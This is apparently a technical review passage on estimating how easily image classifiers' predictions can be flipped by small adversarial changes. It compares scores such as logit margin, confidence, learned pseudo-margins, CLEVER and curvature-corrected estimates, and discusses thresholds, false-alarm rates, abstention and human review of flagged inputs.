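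This test measures whether the images at the two ends of a ranking look different. The most stable images tended to be bright, with an object that stood out from its background, a pattern that a small network can learn to recognise. But a score that measured only brightness would also do very well on this test, even if it were unrelated to fragility. The test also leaves out most of the CIFAR-10 images, which fall between the extremes. And with only 50 test images, random guessing would score 58% or better about one time in six. The comparison shows that stability is related to visible features of an image, while confidence mostly isn't. The correlations are better evidence that confidence is a poor estimate of stability.

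### Calibration and fragility

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size.

Calibration is separate from ranking. A model with 90% accuracy that gave every input a confidence of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence couldn't rank any input above another. A badly calibrated model could still rank every input correctly.

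Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, provide the best evidence for using confidence as a score on ordinarily trained models. They used a minimum-norm attack to measure the ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example for test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then divided each set into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest to attack. Average confidence rose with distance on all three data sets, so confidence carries some information about how easily an image can be attacked. However, these averages can hide large differences within a group, and they didn't report how well confidence ranked individual images.

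Accuracy also rose with distance, but in every group it was lower than the group's average confidence. The gap was generally largest for the most fragile images, so overconfidence reduces the difference in confidence between fragile and robust inputs. ImageNet was a partial exception, because confidence was relatively well calibrated on its most fragile images. Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger training set and less overfitting may explain this. They also warn that confidence on training images is close to 100% in every group, so an operator testing confidence as a score needs images that the model hasn't trained on.

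They then used fragility to improve calibration. During training, they softened the target labels more for images that were easier to attack, so that the network would learn to be less confident on them. On CIFAR-10, expected calibration error fell from 2.49% to 0.64%, compared with 0.80% for temperature scaling. This could also make confidence a better fragility score, but they didn't test that.

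Disagreement between copies of a network could also serve as a score. The same researchers trained five copies from different starting points and found that predicted probabilities varied most between copies on the most fragile images. To measure this disagreement, an operator would have to run every copy on each input.

Adversarial training reduces overconfidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same architectures. It reports an average calibration error on unmodified CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for the robust models and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. These figures are probably mislabelled. Confidence can't exceed 1, so an overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, and ordinary CIFAR-10 models are wrong far less than 67% of the time. The figures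 look more like average confidence on wrong predictions, which would fit the paper's main conclusion.

Despite the difference in overconfidence, confidence separated right from wrong predictions about equally well for both kinds of model on unmodified images. That comparison did not test whether confidence identifies fragile predictions. Lower overconfidence also does not protect against tampering. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports attacks that make confidence unreliable without changing accuracy, even on adversarially trained models.

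### Comparing the two scores on the same models

These results are compatible with the strong ones for the logit margin because the studies tested different things:

| Study | Training | Score | What the score had to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngnawé and colleagues | Adversarial | Logit margin | Distance to a different label |
| Raina and Gales | Ordinary | Confidence | Whether that distance was very small or very large |
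| Qin and colleagues | Ordinary | Average confidence of a group | Distance to a different label |
| Han and colleagues | Ordinary or with a gradient penalty | Confidence | Stability under random noise |
| Grabinski and colleagues | Ordinary and adversarial | Confidence | Wrong predictions |

The difference in training may matter most. The logit margin might do as badly as confidence on ordinarily trained networks, while confidence might do nearly as well as the logit margin on adversarially trained ones. Han and colleagues found stronger correlations on more robust networks, which is some evidence for the latter.

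No study found as of December 2026 compares confidence with the logit margin on the same adversarially trained models, using the measured distance from each input to a different label. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the logit margin with the exact feature margin and, for the models DI0 and XU80, with a score learned from the model's features, but not with confidence. Adding confidence to their experiment would require no further attacks, because the distances they measured could be used to evaluate both scores.

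*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the computation in randomized smoothing with a fast score and a threshold. The simplest score it gives as an example is the model's top class score. The threshold limits how often, on average, the system approves an input whose label an attacker has flipped. In an ImageNet test with a limit of 5%, the method approved 56.1% of images, using one forward pass per image plus 50 to choose the label. Full randomized smoothing approved 70.1%, using 1,950 passes per image plus the same 50 for the label. The limit holds even for a poor score, which leads to a stricter threshold and fewer approvals, so the guarantee is not evidence that confidence ranks inputs well.

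An operator who has measured distances for a sample of inputs can compute τ and FPR@95 for confidence in seconds and use either confidence or the logit margin, whichever does better. Without such a test, the logit margin is the safer choice on an adversarially trained model, because direct evidence supports it and its ranking doesn't depend on temperature. Confidence is unlikely to work on a model like DI0 or XU80, where the logit margin fails, because it adds information about the other rival classes but none about how steeply the logits change around each input.

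## Scores learned from features or computed from gradients

The logit margin leaves out how steeply the logits change around an input, so it ranks inputs badly on a model where that slope varies widely. An operator can train a small extra network that uses the model's features to estimate each input's distance to the decision boundary. This takes hours of preparation but almost no time per input. Measuring the slope from gradients takes no preparation but adds at least one backward pass to every prediction.

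### Pseudo-margins

Ngnawé and colleagues trained an extra network for each of DI0 and XU80, the two CIFAR-10 models on which the logit margin failed. They used an attack to measure the input margins of 5,000 random training images, then trained the extra network to output a pseudo-margin, which is a prediction of an image's input margin from its last-layer features.

The extra network has five fully connected layers of 512 units, with ReLU between the layers and a sigmoid at the end, which keeps the output between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average squared error

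(1/n) Σ ( m(h(x)) − d(x) )²

where m is the extra network, h(x) is the list of features and d(x) is the measured distance. Ngnawé and colleagues held back 1,000 of the images for validation, which left 4,000 for fitting.

| Model | Score | τ | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.56% |
| DI0 | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51.13% |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.42% |
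| XU80 | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33.00% |

These are large improvements, but many false alarms remain. On XU80, catching 95% of the fragile images still requires flagging a third of the robust ones, about the same share as the logit margin flags on DM0. On DI0 it requires flagging half of them, a larger share than the logit margin flags on any of the other 30 CIFAR models tested under ℓ∞. In a test set of 10,000 images, the operator would get at least 2,100 false alarms on either model.

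The features limit how accurate any pseudo-margin can be. If the model maps two images to the same features, both get the same pseudo-margin, even if one is much closer to the decision boundary. This may be why τ stays near 0.6, but too little training data could also be the reason. The extra network takes 512 features as input and has about 1.3 million weights to fit to 4,000 distances. An operator can check whether data is the problem by training the extra network on half the images. If τ drops noticeably, attacking more images would probably raise it.

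A lower squared error also doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose two inputs have margins of 6 and 10, in units of 1/255. Estimates of 9 and 13 put them in the right order, with a total squared error of 18. Estimates of 8.5 and 7.5 put them in the wrong order, but training would favour them because their total squared error is only 12.5. A loss that penalises misordered pairs would suit the task better.

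Using training images may also make the score less accurate. The model has already learned to resist attacks on those images, so their margins and features may differ from those of new inputs. An operator with spare images that the model hasn't trained on should use those instead, and keep them separate from the images used to test the score.

The same attack supplied the distances for both training and testing. If it overestimates the margins of some recognisable kind of image, the extra network can learn the overestimates, and they will look correct in testing. The attack was least reliable on the model DI0. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each image would reduce the risk. Ngnawé and colleagues also point out that the method won't work if the attack cannot change the model's prediction on enough images.

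Once trained, the extra network adds very little computation, because the classifier has already produced the features. Most of the computation goes into attacking the 5,000 images, which would take about 1.7 hours at the speed Croce and Hein reported for FAB with ten restarts.

### A detector for a model it was not trained on

An operator may need to score inputs to a model they can't run attacks on, perhaps because it isn't finished or another company runs it. Raina and Gales built a detector for this case. They trained it on three ordinarily trained CIFAR networks (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) and tested it on a fourth, a WideResNet.

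For each of the three networks, a small model with one hidden layer uses an image's features to estimate the probability that the image is attackable. The training labels came from a one-step gradient attack on 10,000 images. The detector averages the three probabilities and raises the average to a power, since fewer images are attackable on every network than on any single one. The power doesn't change how the images rank, so it has no effect on F1 at the best threshold. A separate set of small models detects robust images in the same way.

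The table compares the F1 of the detector with that of the target network's confidence. The last two columns count only images that are attackable (or robust) on all four networks, or on the target and none of the others.

| Task | Data set | Target network: detector / confidence | All four networks: detector / confidence | Target only: detector / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find attackable images | CIFAR-10 | 0.683 / 0.693 | 0.682 / 0.660 | 0.006 / 0.010 |
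| Find attackable images | CIFAR-100 | 0.874 / 0.845 | 0.831 / 0.792 | 0.018 / 0.018 |
| Find robust images | CIFAR-10 | 0.435 / 0.501 | 0.251 / 0.030 | 0.254 / 0.300 |
| Find robust images | CIFAR-100 | 0.385 / 0.134 | 0.565 / 0.026 | 0.055 / 0.042 |

The detector's clearest advantage is in finding images that are robust on all four networks. It can't detect weaknesses specific to the target because it uses no information from the target. If an operator replaced the WideResNet with a different model, every image would keep the same score, even if the new model had quite different decision boundaries.

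Such weaknesses were rare in this experiment. The detector's best F1 on CIFAR-10 was 0.006, which means that they made up at most 0.3% of the images, or about 30 of the 10,000 test images. If they had been more common, flagging every image would have scored higher. A larger group, up to about 11%, were attackable on the target but not on at least one of the other three networks. At identifying these images, the target's confidence had an F1 of 0.239 and the detector 0.206. All four networks had ordinary training on the same data, so they probably shared many weaknesses. An adversarially trained target might share fewer.

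The detector's labels came from a weak attack, so Raina and Gales checked whether stronger attacks would produce a different ranking of the images. They measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ but usually gives larger values. The correlation between the one-step attack's ranking and PGD's ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the three networks and two data sets. Rankings from two quite different attacks, C&W and L-BFGS, correlated nearly as well with the one-step ranking, with a lowest value of 0.82.

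This suggests that one-step distances can be good enough for learning a ranking on ordinarily trained networks. But the distances differ between attacks. When Raina and Gales measured the test distances with PGD, they lowered the cut-off for attackable images from 0.05 to 0.03 and the cut-off for robust images from 0.39 to 0.10. With the resulting labels, the detector was better than the target's confidence at finding attackable images on CIFAR-10 (0.797 to 0.694) but worse at finding robust ones (0.146 to 0.195). Attacks may also give much less similar results on a model with masked gradients.

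An operator who can run and attack the target should train on the target's own features instead. The resulting score is close to a pseudo-margin, but it is trained on a yes-or-no label rather than a distance.

### Dividing the logit gap by its slope

Gradients give an estimate of the input margin without any training. Let i be the predicted class and let g_j(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) be its lead over class j. For a small change δ, the lead is approximately

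g_j(x + δ) ≈ g_j(x) + ∇g_j(x) · δ

Hölder's inequality limits how much the last term can reduce the lead. It can't exceed ‖∇g_j(x)‖_q times the size of δ, where ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that measures δ, and a change in the worst direction reaches this limit. The smallest change that closes the gap is therefore the gap divided by the gradient norm. Taking the nearest rival gives the first-order distance:

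d₁(x) = min_{j≠i} g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖_q

For a linear classifier, this is the exact input margin. It also corrects the order of Q and R in the earlier example, where P, Q and R had logit margins of 1, 3 and 2. If the slope at each input equals the average slope on the way to the boundary, dividing the logit margin by that slope gives the true input margins of 4/255, 6/255 and 10/255.

Each rival class needs its own backward pass. At 10 ms per pass, a model with ten classes needs 90 ms, about as long as six steps of PGD, and one with a thousand classes needs about 10 s. Checking only the runner-up takes 10 ms but may miss a nearer boundary. A reasonable compromise is to check the few rivals with the smallest logit gaps.

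The estimate goes wrong when the slope changes between the input and the boundary. Suppose that the lead is 2, the gradient norm is 100, and the lead after moving a distance r in the steepest direction is

g(r) = 2 − 100r + ½κr²

where κ is the curvature. The first-order distance is 2/100 = 0.02, or 5.1/255, whatever the value of κ.

| Curvature κ | First-order distance | Distance at which the lead reaches zero |
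|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1/255 | 5.1/255 |
| −5,000 | 5.1/255 | 3.7/255 |
| 2,000 | 5.1/255 | 7.1/255 |
| 3,000 | 5.1/255 | never, along this line |

With a budget of 4/255, the second input is fragile, but its first-order distance suggests it is robust. With a budget of 6/255, the third input is robust along this line, but its first-order distance suggests it is fragile. In the last row, the lead falls to 0.33 at a distance of 8.5/255 and then rises, though a change in another direction might still flip the label. An iterative attack such as FAB handles curvature by recomputing the gradient at each step. The first-order distance is in effect the first step of such an attack.

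The first-order distance may have smaller errors on adversarially trained models. Han and colleagues note that robust training makes a model more nearly linear around each input, and their gradient-based estimates were more accurate on networks they had made more robust. But Ngnawé and colleagues did not test the first-order distance on DI0 or XU80, so it is unknown whether it would rank inputs better than a pseudo-margin there. An operator who has already measured distances for 10,000 images can test this in about 15 minutes, at 90 ms per image.

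Flat regions are a more serious problem than moderate curvature. If the gradient at an input is almost zero, the first-order distance estimate is very large, even if the logits drop sharply a short distance away. The score is therefore unreliable on any model whose gradients caused the attacks to miss adversarial examples.

### The steepest slope nearby

One way to guard against a changing slope is to divide by the steepest slope anywhere near the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score based on this idea, called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). Let L_j be the largest value of ‖∇g_j‖_q within a distance R of the input. The lead over class j can't fall by more than L_j for each unit of distance, so no change smaller than

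min( min_{j≠i} g_j(x)/L_j , R )

can flip the label. If κ is −5,000 in the example above and R is 0.02, the steepest slope along the line is 200 and the bound is 0.01, or 2.6/255. This is safely below the true distance of 3.7/255. A larger R gives a looser bound, since it may take in steeper slopes that an attacker would never reach. At R = 0.1 the steepest slope is 600 and the bound is only 0.85/255.

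Nobody can compute L_j exactly for a large network, so Weng and colleagues estimate it from samples. They compute the gradient norm at 1,024 random points around the input, record the largest value, and repeat this 500 times. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, if the distribution of such maxima converges as the number of points grows, it converges to one of three families. Weng and colleagues fit the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper endpoint, to the 500 maxima and use that endpoint as their estimate of L_j.

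CLEVER needs too many gradients to score each image as it arrives. On one graphics card, a batch of 1,024 gradients took 2.9 s on the fastest of three ImageNet networks (MobileNet) and 8.9 s on the slowest (Inception-v3). Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough. For one image and one rival class, 50 batches take between 2.4 and 7.4 minutes, and the full 500 take between 24 and 74 minutes. They describe this amount of computation as feasible, which is fair for studying a network on a sample of images.

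The steepest slope is only an estimate, so the resulting lower bound isn't a certificate. Random points in a space with thousands of dimensions may all miss a small region where the slope is much steeper, and a distribution fitted to those points can't reveal it. The bound is wrong whenever an attack succeeds with a smaller change, and Weng and colleagues checked how often this happened. Under ℓ2, it happened for 15% to 25% of the images on Inception-v3, depending on the target class, but for at most 4% on MobileNet and ResNet-50.

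Under ℓ∞, no score on the three ImageNet networks exceeded the distance that an attack found, but the scores were far below those distances. The bound was also loose on a small CIFAR network, where CLEVER averaged 0.002 and the better of two attacks averaged 0.018, nine times as much. A loose bound could still rank inputs well if it were too low by about the same factor for each one. Weng and colleagues mainly compared averages across networks, which doesn't show whether this is the case.

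Like the first-order distance, CLEVER is unreliable in flat regions. If a network's output changes in sudden steps, the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point, and the score rises to its maximum, R, however close the boundary is. The theorem does not apply to such networks, but an operator who runs the code on one will still get a score that suggests the input is hard to attack.

### Estimates of stability under random noise

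Han and colleagues use gradients to estimate the probability that an image keeps its label under random Gaussian noise. This probability can rank inputs differently from the input margin, but the calculation starts from the same first-order distances.

The direct method is Monte Carlo sampling: add noise to the image many times and count how often the label survives. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image for a stable answer. Their Taylor estimator replaces the copies with a formula. With two classes, it is

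p ≈ Φ( g(x) / (σ‖∇g(x)‖₂) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The expression in brackets is the first-order ℓ2 distance divided by σ. An image two standard deviations from the boundary keeps its label about 98% of the time.

With more than two classes, the angles between the boundaries also matter. Suppose an image is one standard deviation from each of two boundaries. If the boundaries are at right angles, the label stays the same with probability 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.71. If they coincide, the probability is 0.84, because any noise that crosses one also crosses the other. The estimator accounts for the angles through the correlations of a multivariate normal distribution. As σ shrinks, the nearest boundary accounts for almost all the risk, and the ranking approaches that given by the first-order distance.

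The gradient at an image may be a poor guide to the slope further away. The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) estimator instead uses the straight-line approximation that fits best on average across the noisy neighbourhood. It averages the leads and gradients over several noisy copies of the image, and five copies were enough. In tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the MMSE estimator came closest to the Monte Carlo result, the Taylor estimator was slightly behind, and softmax confidence was the least accurate. All the estimates were more accurate with less noise.

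Han and colleagues also derive limits on the errors of both estimators when the boundaries are curved. The published formulas multiply the contributions of the rival classes, so one flat boundary would reduce the limit to zero even if another were strongly curved. With three or more classes, the measured errors are safer to rely on than these formulas.

Their text reports that the Taylor estimator was 35 times as fast as Monte Carlo sampling and the MMSE estimator 17 times as fast. The runtimes that they list for 50 images imply much larger speed-ups:

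| Method | Noisy copies per image | Processor time | Graphics card time | Speed-up on processor | Speed-up on graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 6,071 s | 1,196 s | – | – |
| Taylor | none | 8 s | 2 s | 759 times | 598 times |
| MMSE | 5 | 41 s | 6 s | 148 times | 199 times |

The times are listed in whole seconds, so the speed-ups for the shortest ones are rough. A listed time of 2 s could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 s, so that speed-up is between about 480 and 800. On the graphics card, the Taylor estimator took about 0.04 s per image and the MMSE estimator 0.12 s. Both are fast enough for many live systems, at least with ten classes.

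An operator worried about sensor noise could use either estimator unchanged. For deliberate attacks, it makes more sense to stop halfway through the Taylor calculation and use the smallest first-order distance.

### Adding curvature

Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, correct the first-order distance for curvature. Their estimator, Quad-CLEVER, appeared in September 2026 and applies to object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in an image. The change of interest is not a different label but a missed pedestrian. In place of the logit gap, they use

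g(x) = ln s(x) − ln t

where s(x) is the detector's confidence that the box contains a person and t is the threshold for reporting one. The detector misses the person once g falls to zero.

Let b be the Euclidean norm of the gradient of g, and let κ be the curvature in the direction in which g falls fastest. Solving the quadratic for the first point where g reaches zero gives

r = 2g / ( b + √(b² − 2κg) )

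If κ is zero, this is g/b, the first-order distance. In the earlier one-number example, where the lead is 2 − t − t², we have g = 2, b = 1 and κ = −2. The formula gives 4/(1 + 3) = 1, the true margin, while the first-order distance is 2. If 2κg is larger than b², the quadratic never reaches zero and the formula gives no real value. An implementation needs a rule for these inputs, such as ranking them as the most robust.

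A Hessian-vector product gives the curvature, the second derivative in one direction, without computing the full matrix of second derivatives. Computing the curvature and the gradient takes the equivalent of a few passes per person, while CLEVER takes many thousands. An image's score is the smallest value among the people in it.

Xu and colleagues tested the score on YOLOv8s, a widely used detector, by comparing it with the number of steps an attack needed to make the detector miss someone.

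| Data set | Spearman correlation, PGD | Spearman correlation, TOG |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (driving scenes) | 0.975 | 0.607 |
| EventPed (pedestrians, some at night or partly hidden) | 0.922 | 0.701 |

TOG is an attack designed for object detectors. A separate breakdown in the paper gives slightly different totals, including 0.735 instead of 0.701 for TOG on EventPed. These values are Spearman correlations, so they look higher than the equivalent τ would. For normally distributed data, a Spearman correlation of 0.975 corresponds to a τ of about 0.86. A correlation of 0.607 corresponds to about 0.43, the same as the τ of the logit margin on XU80.

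The number of steps is also only an indirect measure of distance. Every step in the PGD test was the same small size, so the number of steps is roughly proportional to distance when the attack moves in a nearly straight line. The high PGD correlation therefore suggests that Quad-CLEVER tracks distance well on this detector. The TOG results show that the order of the images depends partly on the attack. On BDD100K, the TOG correlation fell from 0.74 for images with one person to 0.50 for images with three, perhaps because the smallest score describes only one person.

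It isn't clear how much the curvature term contributes, since Xu and colleagues don't report correlations for the first-order distance alone. The term may also have no effect on many classifiers, because a network built from ReLU and linear layers is piecewise linear. Its slope changes only at the joins between pieces, so the second derivative of a logit gap is zero almost everywhere and Quad-CLEVER would reduce to the first-order distance. (The logarithm of a confidence is curved even if the logits are not.) An operator with a ReLU classifier could instead compute a second gradient a short distance away in the steepest direction and estimate the curvature from the change in slope.

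### Testing stability with mild image changes

An approach that seems simpler is to alter the input slightly a few times and check whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh tested a score of this kind in October 2026, using the six mild alterations, such as rotation and blur, from their work on logit margins. Their consistency score gives equal weight to the share of alterations that leave the label unchanged and to how little the confidence changes.

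They tested whether the consistency score could pick out wrong predictions on unaltered images, which is a different task from finding fragile inputs. Confidence, measured as maximum softmax probability, did better. Across 16 combinations of network and data set, using pretrained convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, the average AUROC was 0.819 for the consistency score and 0.876 for confidence, a difference of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Label stability alone scored 0.700. The consistency score also did worse than confidence on vision transformers (0.855 against 0.891) and on networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10 (0.904 against 0.920).

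The score needs seven forward passes per image, one for the original and six for the altered copies, and it took 7.9 to 15.2 times as long as a single prediction. On the CIFAR-10 networks, averaging the predictions over altered copies was a better use of extra passes. The average confidence had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence.

Kalita and Singh explain the redundancy with their inequality for label flips, which involves only the logit margin and the displacement, meaning how far a change moves the logits. The clean output already contains the margin, so stability can add information only if the displacement differs between right and wrong predictions with the same clean logits.

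To test this, they sorted images into ten groups by logit margin and used the displacement to predict errors within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, where a second score would be most useful, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508. The images whose labels flipped were mostly those with small margins, so they could already be identified from the margin.

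The displacement might be more useful for finding fragile inputs. It was almost uncorrelated with the logit margin on the convolutional networks, and it depends on how steeply the logits change around an image, which the margin doesn't measure. Dividing the margin by the displacement would roughly approximate the first-order distance without a backward pass. The estimate would be noisy because a mild change rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change moves a logit gap only about 1/55 as much as the worst change of the same ℓ2 length. Kalita and Singh didn't compare their scores with distances measured by attacks, so this use remains untested.

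### Requirements of each method

For a model like DI0 or XU80, only the pseudo-margin has published results on the model itself, so it is the natural score to try first. An operator can also compute the first-order distance on the same held-out images and compare the two scores' τ and FPR@95. The operator could also give the small network the first-order distance as an extra input, since Ngnawé and colleagues gave theirs only the features.

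The passes in this table are in addition to the ordinary prediction.

| Method | Extra passes per input | Training data | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-margin | none, only a small network | 5,000 images with attack-measured distances | Input margin |
| Raina and Gales's detector | 3 forward, through other models | 10,000 images, attacked on each of three models | Probability that an image is attackable on every model |
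| First-order distance | 1 backward per rival class | none | Input margin, if the slope is constant |
| CLEVER | 51,200 to 512,000 forward and backward per rival class | none | Lower bound on the input margin |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 10,000 forward | none | Probability of keeping the label under random noise |
| Taylor estimator | 1 backward per rival class | none | The same probability, if the slope is constant |
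| MMSE estimator | 5 forward, and 5 backward per rival class | none | The same probability, from an average slope |
| Quad-CLEVER | 1 backward and 1 Hessian-vector product per person | none | Distance to a missed detection |
| Consistency score | 6 forward | none | Stability of label and confidence under mild changes |

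## Setting a threshold and deciding what happens to flagged inputs

A score only ranks inputs, so to act on it an operator needs a threshold and a rule for handling flagged inputs. Every input that scores at or below the threshold is flagged. The right threshold and rule depend on how common fragile inputs are and how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do.

### Choosing the threshold

The operator starts with held-out inputs already labeled fragile or robust by an attack. To catch 95% of the fragile inputs, the operator lists their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score 95% of the way up the list. The robust inputs don't affect the threshold, but they show how many false alarms it will cause.

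With 200 fragile inputs in the sample, a threshold at the 190th lowest score catches exactly 95% of them. On new fragile inputs, a threshold set this way catches 94.5% on average, and the true rate for any one sample typically falls between 91% and 97%. Using the 191st score raises the average to just over 95%. An operator who wants to be at least 95% sure of catching at least 95% of new fragile inputs has to use the 196th score, which allows four misses in the sample (2%) instead of ten. A larger sample reduces the safety margin needed, so with 2,000 fragile inputs the operator could allow about 83 misses, or just over 4%.

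An operator cannot reuse one model's threshold on another. AD10 and MD0 are both ResNet-18 models, but AD10's threshold is 1.20 and MD0's is 11.04. Using 1.20 on MD0 would miss every fragile image with a margin between those values, and using 11.04 on AD10 would probably flag nearly every image. On CIFAR-100, Ngnawé and colleagues found a narrower range of thresholds, from 1.36 to 3.42, but it is still too wide for models to share one.

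A single threshold can also work better for some classes than for others. Ngnawé and colleagues found that robust models often protect some classes better than others. On a margin-consistent model, the logit margins reflected these differences and ranked images well within each class, but on a weakly consistent model, ranking quality varied a lot between classes. A threshold that catches 95% of fragile images overall could catch a much smaller share of those in one class, so it is worth computing the catch rate separately for each predicted label.

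The 95% target is only a convention. Suppose that handling a flagged input incurs a loss of 1, whether or not the input is fragile, and that missing a fragile input incurs a loss of 20. If an input has probability p of being fragile, leaving it unflagged has an expected loss of 20p, so flagging is better whenever p is above 5%. The operator can estimate p by grouping held-out inputs with similar scores and counting the fragile ones in each group, then set the threshold at the score where p falls to 5%.

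Sometimes the number of flagged inputs staff can handle determines the threshold. If 3,500 of 10,000 inputs are fragile and staff can review only 500, they can catch at most about 14% of the fragile inputs, even with a perfect scoring method.

### How many alarms to expect

RE80, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, has an FPR@95 of 13.87%. DI0, where the logit margin fails, has an FPR@95 of 82.56%. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 35% are fragile, which is realistic for RE80. RE80 labels 87.3% of test images correctly and 60.7% correctly under attack, so 26.6% are correctly labeled but fragile. At most another 12.7% could be both mislabeled and fragile, so the total fragile share is between 26.6% and 39.3%.

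At either false-alarm rate, the threshold flags 3,325 of the 3,500 fragile inputs and misses 175. At RE80's rate, it also flags about 902 of the 6,500 robust inputs (13.87%). The table shows the same calculation for DI0's rate and for a stream in which only 5% of inputs are fragile.

| Share fragile | FPR@95 | Fragile inputs flagged | Robust inputs flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are correct | Fragile inputs missed |
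|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 13.87% | 3,325 | 902 | 4,227 | 79% | 175 |
| 35% | 82.56% | 3,325 | 5,366 | 8,691 | 38% | 175 |
| 5% | 13.87% | 475 | 1,318 | 1,793 | 26% | 25 |
| 5% | 82.56% | 475 | 7,843 | 8,318 | 6% | 25 |

At DI0's rate, flags are close to useless. They cover 87% of the inputs, and a flagged input is only slightly more likely to be fragile than one picked at random (38% against 35%). About 13% of the unflagged inputs are also fragile, compared with 3% at RE80's rate, because the same 175 misses are in a much smaller group.

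The last two rows show the effect of the base rate. With the same score and threshold, the share of flags that are correct drops from 79% to 26% when fragile inputs become rarer, because there are more robust inputs to flag by mistake. An operator who measured 79% on a test set and then deployed the model on easier images would find that most flags were wrong.

These rows apply only if the proportions of fragile and robust inputs change while the inputs within each group stay similar. They don't apply if the operator makes fragile inputs rarer by choosing a smaller perturbation budget. The robust group then gains many inputs just outside the new budget, which are the hardest to tell apart from fragile inputs, so the operator has to choose the threshold again.

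A cost-based threshold also depends on the base rate. Suppose 35% of held-out inputs are fragile overall, but half of those with a particular score are. That score is then about 1.86 times as common among fragile inputs as among robust ones. In a stream where 5% of inputs are fragile, an input with the same score has only about a 9% chance of being fragile.

### Abstaining and asking a person

The simplest response to a flag is to give no label. At RE80's rate, with 35% of inputs fragile, the system would then answer only 58% of the time.

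RE80 mislabels 12.7% of unmodified images. Even if all of those errors fell among the flagged 42%, abstaining on ordinary traffic would be worthwhile only where a missing answer does less than about 0.3 times as much harm as a wrong one. Abstaining is easier to justify where attacks are likely, or where a safe fallback causes little disruption, such as keeping a gate closed for another second.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that earlier studies of adversarial robustness often counted the rejection of any altered image as a success, however slight the alteration. This matters because a self-driving car that rejects a barely altered speed-limit sign may need a human to take over. Their example of this scoring problem is CCAT, which trains a classifier to have low confidence on attacked images so that they can be rejected.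 On handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy was 75.50% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 when every rejection of an altered image counted as a success. But for 99.30% of the test images, a change no larger than 0.02 could make it reject the image.

Chen and colleagues instead charge for rejections according to the size r of the change that caused them. One of their cost functions is

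(1 − r/ε)^t

where a higher t makes the cost fall faster. With t = 1 and a budget of 8/255, an attacker who forces a rejection with a change of 2/255 causes a loss of 0.75, while one who needs 6/255 causes a loss of 0.25. A wrong label costs 1, and so does rejecting a clean image. A classifier's total robust loss is the worst loss that an attacker can cause on each input, averaged over inputs.

They also analyse a two-class classifier that rejects everything within a distance δε of its decision boundary. With ε = 8/255 and δ = 1/4, the rejection band extends 2/255 on each side. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker must push an image across the boundary and out of the far side of the band. A correctly labeled image is safe from this if its input margin is above 6/255, compared with 8/255 without rejection. But forcing a rejection takes a smaller change, since an image 7/255 from the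 boundary reaches the band after a change of 5/255.

The theorem combines these two effects. If rejections count as errors only when the change is at most αε, the classifier's error rate is no higher than the ordinary robust error of the original classifier at a budget of

max( (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε )

With α = 1/2, both terms equal 6/255, so the bound is better than it is without rejection. With α = 1, which counts every rejection as an error, the first term is 10/255 and the bound is worse.

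Abstaining on every fragile input is the case δ = 1. No change within the budget can then make the system accept a wrong label in place of a correct one. But an attacker can make the system abstain on any input within 16/255 of the boundary, including many that were originally robust. The theorem also assumes that the classifier knows each distance exactly. A fragility score only approximates that distance, so some fragile inputs stay outside the band. Chen and colleagues used the analysis to design CPR, a defence that combines adversarial training with rejection of inputs whose predictions are inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, CPR reduced the total robust loss by at least 7.3%, under both the attacks used in training and new ones.

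Flagged inputs can be sent to a person so that they still get answers. People are well suited to this because a change within the usual budgets doesn't alter what a picture shows. However, the number of flags can make review slow. At 10 seconds each, 4,227 flags would take nearly 12 hours.

Reviewers would also find that most flagged predictions were right. On RE80, at least two thirds of fragile test images are classified correctly, because 26.6% of all test images are fragile but correctly classified and at most 12.7% are misclassified. A reviewer who keeps confirming labels may stop looking carefully, so the operator should explain that a flag marks a label that an attacker could easily change.

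### Attacking only the flagged inputs

Another option is to run compute-heavy checks only on flagged inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the logit margin to decide which inputs get formal verification or a more thorough attack.

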